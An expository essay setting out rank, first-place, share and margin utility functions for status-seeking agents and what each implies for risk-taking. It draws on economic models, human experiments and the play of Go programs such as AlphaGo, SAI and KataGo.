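# Rank, share and margin: three formal versions of a desire for status and the risks of each

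## Three ways to write a desire for status

A desire for status is a desire to stand well in comparison with others. The comparison may be of wealth, territory, computing power or any other quantity, and an agent's holdings are the amount it has. A rival's loss can serve this desire as well as the agent's own gain, which distinguishes it from a desire simply to have more. *Social Status in Economic Theory* (Truyts, 2010) recounts how the classical economists took the motive seriously, how their successors set it aside as too "sociological" while theory grew more formal, and how game theory and some awkward findings brought it back.

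"Standing well" is ambiguous. An agent may want to be first, to hold a large share of everything there is, or to be far ahead of its nearest rival. In the middle of the field, an agent would act much the same under any of these desires, since getting more usually helps with all of them. Once it is first, its behavior depends on which desire it has. An agent that wanted only to be first has what it wanted, while one that wanted a larger share can still gain from every unit that somebody else owns. One has to write each desire as a utility function to say exactly where the resulting behavior differs.

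### Utility, and why its differences matter

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. When the agent chooses among guaranteed outcomes, only the order of the numbers matters, so assigning three outcomes the numbers 1, 2 and 3 describes the same preferences as assigning them 1, 2 and 300.

Utilities that show only the order of outcomes cannot rank gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two coin flips. The first leads to outcomes with utilities 2 or 4, and the second to outcomes with utilities 0 or 5. The first looks better because it averages 3 and the second averages 2.5. Changing the best outcome's utility from 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but it raises the second flip's average to 5, so the second now looks better.

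The remedy is to set the numbers using gambles. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until they are indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and they are indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three-quarters, then Bangkok is 0.75.

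John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 when this procedure works. The agent must be able to compare any two options, and its preferences must not be circular. For any outcome it ranks between two others, some lottery over those two must be as good as the middle one. Mixing the same third option into two gambles, in the same proportion, must not reverse the agent's preference between them. An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities. Many people violate the last condition in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, so the theorem describes a coherent agent, which may not be typical.

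The zero and the unit of the scale remain arbitrary, so utilities of 1, 4 and 5 would describe the holidaymaker just as well. For the same reason, a utility of 20 for one agent and 0.5 for another doesn't show which of them cares more. We can still compare their choices, including the odds at which each would take a given gamble.

Two agents can care only about rank, and put the places in the same order, yet accept different gambles. Suppose an agent in second place among three is offered a gamble with a 40% chance of first place and a 60% chance of third. If first, second and third are worth 2, 1 and 0 to the agent, the gamble averages 0.8, which is less than the 1 it gets from staying second, so it declines. If they are worth 10, 1 and 0, the gamble averages 4 and the agent accepts. Robson's 1992 model of status is about gambles of this kind.

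### Ends, means and the people compared

An agent can want status terminally, for its own sake, or instrumentally, as a means to something else. Truyts notes that a high position brings mates, friends, invitations, partnerships and help, and through these often money. He also cites biological evidence that people and other primates respond to status directly. The economist Andrew Postlewaite has argued that the two ways of modelling the desire are equivalent, because a utility function that includes status can serve as shorthand for a fuller model in which status helps the agent get other goods. Bilancini and Boncinelli (2008), in *Redistribution and the Notion of Social Status*, set out both explanations and build their model without choosing between them.

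That neutrality is reasonable for a study of taxes and luxury spending. It is less comfortable for an agent already at the top, because a means loses its value once it stops buying anything, and an end does not. The formulas that follow therefore describe terminal desires. (An instrumental power-seeker, which gathers resources for the sake of a goal unrelated to standing, needs a utility function of another kind.)

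Every comparison also needs a reference group, the agents against whom someone is compared. Truyts describes two surveys that used very different groups. Solnick and Hemenway asked people whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, where "others" meant everyone else. Tversky and Griffin limited the comparison to colleagues, asking about one magazine job that paid $35,000 where colleagues got $38,000 and another that paid $33,000 where colleagues got $30,000. Of the people asked to choose, 85% picked the better-paid job, though 64% of a second set of respondents expected to be happier in the other. An agent can lose first place when the reference group is widened, even if nobody's holdings change.

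### The formulas

Economists usually give status one place in a utility function alongside ordinary consumption. A pure status-seeker is simpler, with only the comparison to care about. Take the list of holdings in its reference group, the agent included, and write:

- x for the agent's own holdings,
- m for the holdings of its best rival,
- T for the total of everyone's holdings,
- k for the number of rivals who hold more than the agent, and t for the number who hold exactly as much.

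The agent's place is then p = 1 + k + t/2. Two agents tied at the top each get place 1.5. The values in the table are for an agent that holds 50 and whose two rivals hold 30 and 20.

| Utility | Formula | Value at 50, 30, 20 | With no rival left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | any g(p) that never rises as p gets larger | g(1) | g(1) |
| First-place | 1 if p = 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Share | x / T | 0.5 | 1 |
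| Margin, as a difference | x − m | 20 | undefined |
| Margin, as a ratio | x / m | 1.67 | undefined |

First-place utility is the extreme case of rank utility, in which second place is worth no more than last. A tie for first counts as 0.

A careless rule for ties spoils the model. In the economist Robert Frank's 1985 formula, a person's status is the fraction of the population at or below their own level. Truyts points out that if everybody buys the same amount of the status good, everybody then has the highest possible status and nobody has a reason to buy more. Hopkins and Kornienko fixed this by counting each person strictly below as 1 and each person exactly level as γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, so that beating someone is always better than tying with them. The half-point for ties in the formula for p corresponds to γ = ½.

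The last column of the table rests on conventions, because all of these desires need someone to be compared with. Counting places from the top puts a lone agent in first place, but counting from the bottom gives a different answer. Hopkins and Kornienko's formula, with γ at ½ and no added constant, gives 5/6 for the first of three agents and only 1/2 for a lone agent, which has nobody below it. They wrote the formula for large populations, so this is not a fault in their model. But an agent built on it would score lower if the agents below it disappeared, while an agent that counts from the top would not.

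Share utility gives a lone agent the full value of 1 however little it owns. Margin utility is undefined for a lone agent because there is no m to subtract. Setting m to zero would make the difference equal to x, so the status-seeker would become an ordinary accumulator, better off with every unit it adds. With m at zero, the ratio would require division by zero.

A rival who has lost everything, unlike one who is gone, still belongs to the reference group, so the difference x − m equals x by the formula, without any convention. The ratio grows without limit as the rival's wealth approaches zero. An agent with 50 is 50 times as rich as a rival with 1, and 500 times as rich as a rival with 0.1.

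### Satiable and bounded

A desire is satiable if some attainable state satisfies it fully, so that more adds nothing. A utility function is bounded if it has a ceiling. A bounded function can still represent an insatiable desire, because it can keep rising toward its ceiling without ever reaching it.

First-place utility is both bounded and satiable, because its ceiling is 1 and the agent reaches it on becoming first. Any rank utility works the same way. Share utility also has a ceiling of 1, but the agent reaches it only when everyone else holds nothing. The desire is therefore satiable if that state is attainable, and otherwise bounded but never satisfied. Margin utility, in its plain form, has no ceiling, and only a limited supply of the resource can stop it from rising.

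One can put a ceiling on margin utility by making it level off as the lead grows. Let L be the lead, and let utility for an agent in front be L / (L + 20). A lead of 20 gives 0.5, a lead of 180 gives 0.9 and a lead of 1,980 gives 0.99. Every further unit still adds utility, so the desire remains insatiable, but the ceiling changes the agent's attitude to risk. An agent with a lead of 20 would refuse to stake that whole lead at even odds, whatever the prize, because any gain would add less than the 0.5 it stood to lose. Bilancini and Boncinelli (2019) make a similar assumption in *Wage inequality, labor income taxes, and the notion of social status*, where they take status to be bounded above.

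### Ordinal and cardinal status

The modern forms descend from a prose description in *The Theory of the Leisure Class*, where Veblen (1899) wrote that people accumulate wealth to rank high in the community. Someone below the normal standard of their class is chronically dissatisfied. Someone who reaches it strains to put an ever wider interval between themselves and the average, and this desire "can scarcely be satiated". The passage combines two of the formulas, since ranking high concerns place while widening the interval concerns margin. The insatiability belongs to margin. Veblen was making a claim about people, and the idea of status does not itself require insatiability.

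James Duesenberry supplied the first formal version in 1949. McCormick (2018) explains in *James Duesenberry as a practitioner of behavioral economics* that he was trying to solve a puzzle in the national data on consumption. He did it by dropping the usual assumption that each consumer's preferences are independent of everyone else's. In his formula, utility depends on a person's own consumption divided by a weighted sum of other people's. This fraction becomes share utility if the sum also includes the person's own consumption and every weight is 1, and the ratio form of margin utility if all the weight is on the strongest rival. Frank's 1985 formula replaced the fraction with rank.

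Economists call the two families cardinal and ordinal. Bilancini and Boncinelli call status ordinal when people care only about their rank, and cardinal when they also care how far ahead or behind they are. Rank and first-place utility are ordinal in this sense, and share and margin utility are cardinal. The terms can be confusing because decision theorists also use them for utility itself. An agent with ordinal status concerns still needs cardinal utilities to choose among gambles. The agent in second place, for example, didn't care about the size of the gaps between holdings, but its choice depended on how much more it valued first place than second, and second than third.

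Whether a model treats status as ordinal or cardinal changes its results. In *Ordinal Vs Cardinal Status*, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2008) swapped the notion of status in Frank's ordinal model and in a cardinal model by Clark and Oswald, and found that a well-known finding from the first and a finding from the second no longer held. In ordinal models, spending on display generally falls as incomes grow more unequal. Hopkins (2021), in *Cardinal Sins*, shows that when people care about distances and enjoy being above others, more inequality can raise such spending for most of them and leave people at every income level worse off.

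Cardinal models differ in how they compare an agent with others and in the benchmark they use. Clark and Oswald found that people who care about the difference between their own consumption and the average are more likely to conform than people who care about the ratio. Many cardinal models measure distance from the average, but margin utility measures it from the best rival. An agent with 50 whose rivals have 30 and 20 leads the best rival by 20 and the rivals' average by 25.

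Cardinal status does not have to be insatiable either. One case Hopkins considers is a person who minds only the distance to those above. Such a person cares intensely about gaps while behind, but has nothing more to gain from the comparison once nobody is above.

### The running example

In all the comparisons, A starts with 50 units of some resource, such as money or territory, B with 30 and C with 20. These three are the whole reference group. Five things can happen, each from this same starting point, and A spends nothing and risks nothing in any of them.

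| Event | A | B | C | A's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 30 | 20 | first |
| A makes 10 | 60 | 30 | 20 | first |
| A takes 10 from B | 60 | 20 | 20 | first |
| A destroys 10 of B's | 50 | 20 | 20 | first |
| Everyone's holdings double | 100 | 60 | 40 | first |
| Everyone gains 10 | 60 | 40 | 30 | first |

In the first three events, A produces units, takes them from B or destroys B's. The other two events affect everyone, one in proportion to what they have and the other in equal amounts. A alone ranks first throughout. When A takes or destroys 10 of B's units, B falls level with C, and both rank 2.5.

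## Rank in a population: Robson's model of status and gambling

Many people insure their houses and also buy lottery tickets, paying both to avoid risk and to take it. This is hard to explain with a utility function of a single shape. If each extra unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before, the function is concave and the agent turns down every fair bet (one that neither gains nor loses money on average). If each extra unit adds more, the function is convex and the agent accepts fair bets. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage proposed that utility is concave at low wealth, convex over a middle range and concave again at the top. Critics objected that the theory did not explain why the convex range should lie where it did.

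Robson (1990), in *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Social and Private Attitudes to Risk*, gave a reason and developed it further in the journal version, Robson (1992), *Status, the Distribution of Wealth, Private and Social Attitudes to Risk*. People in his model have ordinary concave utility for wealth but also care about their rank. Someone who would refuse every fair bet for the money alone may accept one if winning would move them past many people and losing would drop them behind only a few.

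### From rank to risk

Robson writes utility as U(w, N), where w is a person's wealth and N is the fraction of the population that is poorer. Let F(w) be the fraction with wealth below w. Someone with wealth w then has status F(w), so for a given population we can write utility as a function of wealth alone:

V(w) = U(w, F(w)).

Since a change in wealth now brings a change in rank with it, the shape of V tells us which gambles the person will accept. In the simplest case the two concerns just add up, so that U(w, N) = u(w) + aN, where u is concave and a is the weight on status. Then

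V(w) = u(w) + aF(w).

Differentiating once gives

V′(w) = u′(w) + a f(w),

where f is the density of the population, or how many people there are around each level of wealth. An extra unit of wealth is worth its direct value plus the value of overtaking whoever stood within that unit. Differentiating again gives

V″(w) = u″(w) + a f′(w).

Where this expression is positive, V is convex and the person accepts small fair bets. The first term is always negative because u is concave. The second is positive where the number of people at each wealth level rises with wealth, and negative where it falls. So people gamble where sufficiently more people are just above them in wealth than just below.

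Most wealth distributions rise to a single peak and then trail off. Above the peak both terms are negative, and everyone there is more cautious than they would be if they cared only about money. Below the peak the terms have opposite signs, and if a is large enough, status outweighs caution over part of the range. Robson assumes that u bends so sharply near zero that caution outweighs status there, which produces Friedman and Savage's curve.

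An invented example shows the effect. Let u(w) be the square root of w and let a be 2, so that rising from the bottom rank to the top is worth as much as an increase in wealth from 36 to 64. Of every 100 people, 2 have wealth below 10, 8 have between 10 and 20, 20 have between 20 and 30, and 30 have between 30 and 40. The next six bands, each 10 wide, contain 18, 10, 6, 3, 2 and 1 people. Each person in the table can win or lose 10 on the toss of a coin.

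| Wealth | Fraction poorer | Average change in u | Average change in rank | Total change in utility | Takes the bet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | −0.926 | +0.030 | −0.866 | no |
| 20 | 0.10 | −0.152 | +0.060 | −0.032 | no |
| 30 | 0.30 | −0.079 | +0.050 | +0.021 | yes |
| 40 | 0.60 | −0.050 | −0.060 | −0.170 | no |
| 60 | 0.88 | −0.027 | −0.020 | −0.067 | no |
| 80 | 0.97 | −0.018 | −0.005 | −0.028 | no |

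The person with 30 passes 30 people by winning and falls behind 20 by losing, while the person with 40 passes 18 by winning and falls behind 30 by losing. The person with 20 would gain even more rank on average than the person with 30, but can less easily afford to lose the money.

The convex stretch moves with the population's distribution of wealth. If everybody became twice as rich, people would be crowded together at higher levels of wealth, and the gamblers would be found at higher levels too. Friedman and Savage's curve depends on absolute wealth, so it would match this change only if it happened to shift as well.

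The model also implies that an equal distribution of wealth is unstable, in the sense that somebody always has a reason to gamble their way out of it. As people's wealth becomes more nearly equal, the density has to climb very steeply somewhere, so a f′(w) becomes large enough to outweigh any amount of caution. A gambler who rises in rank pushes others down but ignores the harm to them. This is why Robson finds that banning such gambling generally raises total utility, provided that the original distribution was one in which nobody could gain without somebody else losing, although the would-be gamblers themselves are worse off.

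### When rank is the only good

The people in Robson's model want money as well as rank. Stark, Budzinski and Jakubek (2019), in *Pure rank preferences and variation in risk-taking behavior*, consider people who care only about rank. One such utility function is 1/(1 + n − i), where n is the number of people and i is a person's place counted from the bottom. If p is the person's place counted from the top, the function becomes 1/p, so first place is worth 1, second 1/2, third 1/3 and tenth 1/10.

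The steps get larger toward the top. Consider someone in place p who could move up one place with probability q or down one with probability 1 − q. The rise is worth 1/(p − 1) − 1/p, the fall costs 1/p − 1/(p + 1), and the two balance when

q = (p − 1) / 2p.

Someone in second place accepts any chance of success above 25%. In third place the chance has to be above 33%, in tenth above 45%, and far down a long list it approaches 50%. So those just below the top are the most willing to risk a place to gain one. The person at the top can't gain a place at all and would refuse any gamble that might cost them the one they have. (The person in last place is a special case, with no place to lose, and would take any gamble that offered some chance of a rise.)

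This looks like a contradiction of Robson, whose wealthy people are cautious. Part of the difference lies in how the two functions value rank. In the separable version of Robson's model, overtaking one person is worth the same anywhere in the order. In a population of 100 with a at 2, going from second place to first adds 0.02. Under 1/p the same move adds 0.5, about half of all the utility there is to be had from rank. If we replace aN in Robson's formula by a general function h(N), the condition for gambling becomes

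V″(w) = u″(w) + h″(N) f(w)² + h′(N) f′(w) > 0.

The new middle term is positive when h gets steeper toward the top, and it can outweigh the thinning of the population. Robson's more general model allows for this. *Status, Intertemporal Choice, and Risk-Taking* (Ray and Robson, 2012) describes the central case of the 1992 article as one where utility is convex in status.

The models also differ because Stark and colleagues' result concerns gambles over places, while Robson's people bet money. In a thin upper tail, the next person up may be much richer. Suppose it takes a win of G to pass the person above and a loss of L to fall behind the person below. A fair bet between those outcomes succeeds with probability L/(G + L). Combining this with the formula for q, someone in place p accepts when G/L is less than (p + 1)/(p − 1). The gap above can therefore be up to three times the gap below in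 second place, twice in third, and only 1.2 times in eleventh. If each step up in place were worth the same, G would have to be smaller than L, which is Robson's requirement of a thickening population. Caution in the upper tail therefore depends on how steeply the value of a place rises near the top compared with how quickly the population thins out. The two models agree at first place, because nobody is left to pass.

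In the running example, A has 50 units, B has 30 and C has 20, so under 1/p their utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0.33. Suppose somebody outside the group offers them fair bets in whole units. B needs 51 to overtake A. It could stake 9 units for a 30% chance of winning 21, and it would still be ahead of C if it lost. This bet raises B's expected utility to 0.65. Staking all 30 raises it further, to 0.73, by giving B a 59% chance of first place. C can stake all 20 for a 39% chance of first place, which raises its expected utility to 0.59.

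A gains nothing from any bet. It is indifferent to losing up to 19 units, since it would still be first with 31, and it refuses any gamble that might leave it with less than that. It would not prefer an attempt to seize everything, however likely the attempt was to succeed. It is also indifferent among the five events set out earlier, since it stays first in all of them. But this assumes that B and C do nothing, and both have good reason to gamble for A's place, which gives A a reason to secure it.

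### Gambling that never stops

Robson took the distribution of wealth as given. Ray and Robson show that the gambling can go on forever, rather than dying out once the winners and losers have spread far enough apart.

Their model follows families over generations. Each generation inherits some wealth, may gamble any of it at fair odds, then consumes part of its wealth and invests the rest for its children. Status here depends on how much a person consumes compared with everyone else. Investment has diminishing returns, so poorer families tend to catch up with richer ones.

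If nobody gambled, families would converge until almost everyone consumed nearly the same amount. A person who consumed slightly more would then overtake almost the whole population, so everyone would want to make a small bet for the chance to do so. An economy without gambling therefore cannot last. In the long run, every family starts each generation with the same wealth, invests the same amount and gambles the rest. The gambles spread consumption out until utility is a straight line over the range of outcomes, so no further bet is worth taking. Outside that range utility is concave, and nobody takes a bet that could move their consumption there.

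Suppose status is the only good, utility equals the fraction of people who consume less, and everyone has 50 to consume. Everyone then takes a gamble whose result is spread evenly between 0 and 100. A person who ends up with 70 outranks 70% of the population, and one with 100 outranks everybody and has no use for more. Average status is one half, the same as if nobody had gambled and all had tied. Gambling therefore has no benefit on average, but each person would have had a reason to start it. In the fuller model, where people also want consumption for itself, Ray and Robson prove that the long-run outcome is always inefficient.

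The lasting gambling depends on convergence. When Ray and Robson instead assume constant or increasing returns to investment, with status again the only good, they find an equilibrium in which gambling does not last. Each family consumes a fixed fraction of its wealth and keeps its rank indefinitely, so the leader can stay first by doing what everyone else does. When returns diminish, first place lasts one generation and then goes to whoever wins the next round of bets.

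### Tastes or prizes

Hopkins (2018), in *Inequality and Risk-Taking Behaviour*, argues that these models are wrong about who gambles. They imply that people take more risks in more equal societies, and that people in the middle take the most. He cites a survey by Falk and colleagues of 80,000 people in 76 countries, which found more risk-taking where inequality was higher, and an American study in which demand for lottery tickets was highest at low incomes. The lottery evidence is less damaging than the survey, at least for Robson's model, because the gamblers in that model are all below the peak of the distribution and Robson had cited similar figures to support it.

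In Hopkins's model, people start with different amounts of wealth and enter a tournament. Each person divides it between consumption and competing, and those who spend more on competing get better rewards, such as status or marriage partners. Everyone's utility is concave in both consumption and rewards, so nobody has a built-in taste for risk. But the rate at which a person's reward rises with their wealth equals the density of competitors at that level of wealth divided by the density of rewards at that rank. This rate is high when competitors are close together, as in Robson's model, or when rewards are far apart.

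When this rate is high enough, a person who gains one unit of wealth spends more than one extra unit on competing. Their consumption then falls as they get richer, which makes the next unit of wealth more valuable to them than the last, so they become willing to gamble before the tournament begins.

Hopkins gives an example in which wealth is spread evenly between 1 and 5. When the rewards for rank run from 0.25 to 0.75, nobody wants a fair bet. When they run from 0.1 to 0.9, the poorest 36% of the population, those with wealth below 2.44, want one. They gamble because they expect a very poor reward if they don't. So an equal distribution of wealth can be stable after all, provided that the rewards for rank are nearly equal too.

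The disagreement is partly about causes. Hopkins (2012), in an earlier version of *Inequality and Risk-Taking Behaviour*, argued that people compete fiercely because high and low positions bring such different rewards, not because they have an underlying preference for high position. His example was professional tennis, where prize money rises so steeply toward the top that players would compete hard even if their utility for money were concave. Fang, Ke and colleagues (2025) found experimental support for the effect of prizes in *Winning ways*, which let participants choose any distribution for their random performance as long as the average stayed the same. Participants chose long shots when prizes rose ever more steeply toward the top, and likely small gains with a rare large loss when prizes flattened out.

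The mathematics is nearly the same for an agent that wants rank for its own sake as for one that wants the prizes attached to it. The utility the first agent assigns to each place acts as a prize, and the gaps between these utilities determine which gambles it takes. But a tournament organiser can make the actual prizes more equal, which would reduce gambling by people who want rank for the money but not by someone who simply wants to be first.

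### Behavior ahead and behind

Weightlifting offers unusually good data on rank and risk, because lifters must announce each weight before they attempt it. Lifting a heavier weight counts for more, but the attempt is more likely to fail. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, analysed 3,763 athletes at the Olympics and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each athlete has six attempts and rankings change a lot between them, so the researchers could compare the same athlete at different ranks within one competition.

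Lifters took the least risk in first place and the most in sixth, where they announced at least 1.8 kg more than they would have as leaders. That is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Risk-taking then declined, and below seventeenth place it was no different from the leader's. A simpler estimate put sixth place 0.9 kg above first. In that estimate, the largest differences between neighbouring places were 0.4 kg between first and second and 0.24 kg between third, which wins a medal, and fourth, which does not.

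Any rank model would predict the jump after first place, since the leader has no place to gain. The peak at sixth fits the 1/p function less well, because that function would put the peak at second. One reason may be that a place is worth something only if an athlete can reach it, which depends in part on the distances between athletes. Lifters announced 1.2 kg more than usual when the athlete above was close and the one below was far away, and 1.2 kg less when the reverse was true. An agent that cares only about rank therefore still has to consider the gaps when it chooses its risks. But the study can't separate the desire for rank from the desire for medals and money, because the two go together in weightlifting.

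In *Rank matters*, Dijk, Holmén and Kirchler (2014) separated them in the laboratory. They ran 18 sessions, each with ten students who chose investments over twelve periods. Every asset had an average return of zero. One type usually lost 15 tokens but had a one-in-six chance of gaining 75, like a lottery ticket. Another usually gained 15 but had a one-in-six chance of losing 75. A third gained or lost 20 with equal probability. One set of students was paid according to final rank, with 500 kronor for first place and nothing below fifth. A second set saw everyone's ranking but were paid only for their own tokens. A third set saw only their own results.

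Students in last place held more of the lottery-like asset than leaders did, by 23 percentage points when pay depended on rank and by 18 when it did not. The two gaps did not differ significantly, and rank had no effect on students who couldn't see it. Prizes cannot explain the gap among students whose pay did not depend on rank. This is the best evidence here that people care about rank itself, at least in the sense that they act on it when nothing else depends on it.

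The leaders favored the asset with a likely small gain and a rare large loss, which would keep them ahead most of the time but occasionally lead to disaster. "Cautious" is not quite the right word for this choice, because the asset is exactly as variable as the lottery-like one. An agent in first place may avoid gambles that could raise it further and still accept a small chance of ruin, if that is the most likely way to stay there.

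Other studies give mixed results. *Social motives and risk taking in investment decisions* reports that Kirchler and colleagues found in 2018 that anonymous rankings without prizes made financial professionals take more risk but had no such effect on students, which is hard to reconcile with the Gothenburg result. In *Winners and losers in investment competition* (2024), participants raised the risk of their portfolios after falling in rank and lowered it after rising. *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* found no extra risk-taking among professional teams that were behind. Krull, Pelster and Steinorth (2024) found that unequal endowments affected financial risk-taking more than explicit rankings did, so some of what looks like a response to rank may be a response to having less.

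*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested the effect of falling behind in a simulated race to develop AI, where unsafe development brought faster progress. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Their general attitude to risk, measured separately, did not predict these choices. But the eventual winners tended to choose the unsafe option more often than the losers, so participants who were ahead may have got there by taking the same risks they later avoided.

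## First place only: Go programs that play to win

First-place utility is hard to find in people, because those who want to win also want money, comfort and praise. But programmers have built it into software that plays the board game Go, and the game records show how that software plays once it is ahead.

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. At the end, each scores a point for every intersection they occupy or surround. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives bonus points called komi, typically 7.5. The half point prevents ties, so every finished game has a winner and a margin. A programmer can reward a program for winning or for the size of its margin.

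### AlphaGo ahead

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how Google DeepMind built AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional on the full-sized board without a handicap. DeepMind trained one neural network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it in games against earlier versions of itself. A win earned +1 and a loss −1, whatever the score, which is first-place utility on a different scale. A second network, the value network, learned to predict the winner from any position. During a game, AlphaGo explored many possible continuations, averaged the predicted results that followed each move, and played the move it had explored most.

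In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, as explaining that the program maximises its probability of winning rather than the size of the win, so it takes whichever path looks most certain. Andy Okun, reporting from the match for the American Go E-Journal, wrote that AlphaGo had let Ke get that close. This habit had not shown in the previous year's match against Lee Sedol, because every game ended in a resignation before anyone counted the points.

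Hassabis explains the lost points as a way to protect a lead, since a leader might give up three points to close off a line of play that could lose the game. But some of AlphaGo's moves seem to have given up points without making the win any safer. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato et al., 2019) cites two examples from the endgame of one AlphaGo game and explains why they happen. When the chance of winning is already close to 1, a good move and a careless one lead to almost the same chance, and the program has no other measure to tell them apart.

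When all moves have equal average values, AlphaGo's search chooses between them using a bonus that it adds to each value. The bonus is larger for moves that the first network rates as likely, and it shrinks as the search explores them. Wu observes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2020) that, with a similar formula, the search then divides its effort roughly in proportion to the network's prior ratings. So when no move improves the program's chance of winning, it favors the moves that the network rated as likely. In the 2016 version, the network learned those ratings from the moves of human experts, who tend to care about points.

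### AlphaGo behind

The Lee Sedol match did show what happens when the program is losing. AlphaGo had won the first three games and held a strong position in the fourth when Lee played move 78, which it had given a very small probability, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) records that AlphaGo made a mistake on the next move and resigned after move 180. NPR's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports that the value network's output stood at around 70% at move 79 and "dived on move 87", so AlphaGo's estimate still favoured a win for eight moves while its position was getting worse.

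After AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning had fallen, it played some strange moves, which the British Go Association describes as apparently testing Lee. He answered them accurately, and AlphaGo lost points as a result.

Under first-place utility, losing those points didn't matter. A loss by 1 point and a loss by 50 both score −1, so a trap that works only if the opponent blunders is better than a solid move that will certainly lose by a little. An agent in last place gambles for the same reason. It is less clear why AlphaGo chose such poor traps. One likely cause is that the value network scores every move almost the same near a certain loss, as it does near a certain win, so the search has little to guide it toward the best remaining chance.

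### SAI: the chance of winning as a function of points

Rewarding the margin, the obvious remedy, makes a program weaker. Morandin and colleagues explain why in their first paper on SAI, a Go program they built from an open-source imitation of AlphaGo's successor. If the search averages scores, a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a near-certain win by half a point. For example, a 10% chance of winning by 100 points and a 90% chance of losing by 5 average out to a lead of 5.5 points, so the search would rank this gamble above a certain 1-point win.

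Their alternative still rewards only winning, but it asks how the chance of winning would change if the program had more or fewer points. If s is the final lead the program predicts, komi included, and x is a number of imaginary bonus points, the chance of winning is

ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(s + x))).

The curve is S-shaped, and β sets how steep it is. A high β means that the predicted lead is reliable. If β is 1, a program with a predicted lead of 10 points has a 0.99995 chance of winning, and giving up three points lowers that to 0.9991. In an even game, giving up three points lowers the chance from 0.5 to 0.047, a fall about 500 times as large. In general, one more point adds βρ(1 − ρ), which is greatest when ρ is one-half and shrinks toward zero at both ends. This is why the program plays slack moves when it is far ahead and aimless moves when it is far behind.

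SAI avoids this by evaluating moves as if the game were closer than it is. When it leads by 10, it can average its chance of winning over a range of imaginary penalties from 0 to 10 points. In the closer of these imagined games, single points matter again. Two settings, λ and μ, fix the upper and lower ends of the range. The program plays only to win when both are 0, since there is no penalty, but when both are 1 it treats every position as even and tries to win every point.

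Morandin and colleagues tested this on a small 9×9 board. Three strong versions of SAI played against themselves and against a much weaker version. The table gives the strong versions' results as White, with the imaginary penalty switched on only when the program estimated its chance of winning at above 50%.

| λ, μ | Wins against itself | Average margin when it won | Wins against the weak version | Average margin when it won |
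|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| 0.5, 0 | 64.2% | 17.5 | 97.7% | 17.7 |
| 1, 0 | 60.8% | 18.7 | 95.5% | 24.2 |
| 1, 0.5 | 52.5% | 22.4 | 90.7% | 36.2 |

Against the weak version, the mildest setting added ten points to the average win without reducing the number of wins. If the program had given up points in ordinary play only to make winning safer, playing for those points should have made it lose more often. At least against a weak opponent, it must have given up most of them because it was indifferent to the margin. Against an equal opponent, giving up points did make winning safer. The mildest setting reduced wins by five in every hundred, and the strongest by nearly seventeen.

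A comparison with Leela Zero, the open-source program from which SAI descends, supports the same conclusion. Leela Zero plays only to win, and it beat SAI in 359 of 400 games. Each program also played the weak version, and two strong amateurs examined 20 of each program's wins without knowing which program had played them. They estimated Leela Zero's average margin at 6.3 points and SAI's at 16.0, and judged that Leela Zero had avoided wasteful moves in 11 of its 20 games and SAI in 18. The samples are small, but in them the stronger program gave up more of the points it could have won.

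Valuing points also sometimes helped SAI win from far behind. When the weak version started with two stones already on the board, two of the strong versions won less than 5% of their games in one setting tested. With λ at 0.5, which makes the program overrate its chances when it is losing, they won 12.0% and 22.5%. The third strong version did not improve, and the effect was inconsistent in less extreme positions. Still, an agent whose only goal is to win can sometimes do better by acting as if it also valued points.

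### KataGo: a second term for score

KataGo, Wu's program, wants something else outright. Its utility for a final lead of x points is

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b).

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second rises with the score but flattens out in both directions, so it never adds or subtracts more than c, which was 0.4 for most of the main training run. Here b is the width of the board and x₀ is the score the program predicts at the start of each search. Wu added the second term to make KataGo more useful for analysing people's games and for playing with a handicap, where one side starts well ahead.

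Suppose the program can secure a win by exactly 10 points on a full-sized board, or try for a win by 30 at the risk of losing by 10. A program that maximised only its chance of winning would refuse the risk unless success were certain. One that maximised its average margin would accept if the chance of success were above 50%. KataGo's formula favours the attempt when that chance is above 91.4%. The formula still gives winning the most weight, but it lets the program risk defeat for a bigger victory, which AlphaGo never had reason to do.

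The movable x₀ makes the desire for points hard to satisfy. Within one search, the second term soon levels off. But if the program gains 20 points, the next search starts from a prediction 20 points higher, and the curve is steep again around the new score. A bounded utility function that re-centres itself in this way can keep an agent seeking points for as long as there are any to take.

Points also help train a program whose only goal is to win. Wu trained KataGo to predict the final score and the owner of each intersection as well as the winner. Without those predictions, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Final ownership gives the network more to learn from than the result alone, because it locates the part of the board that the network misjudged.

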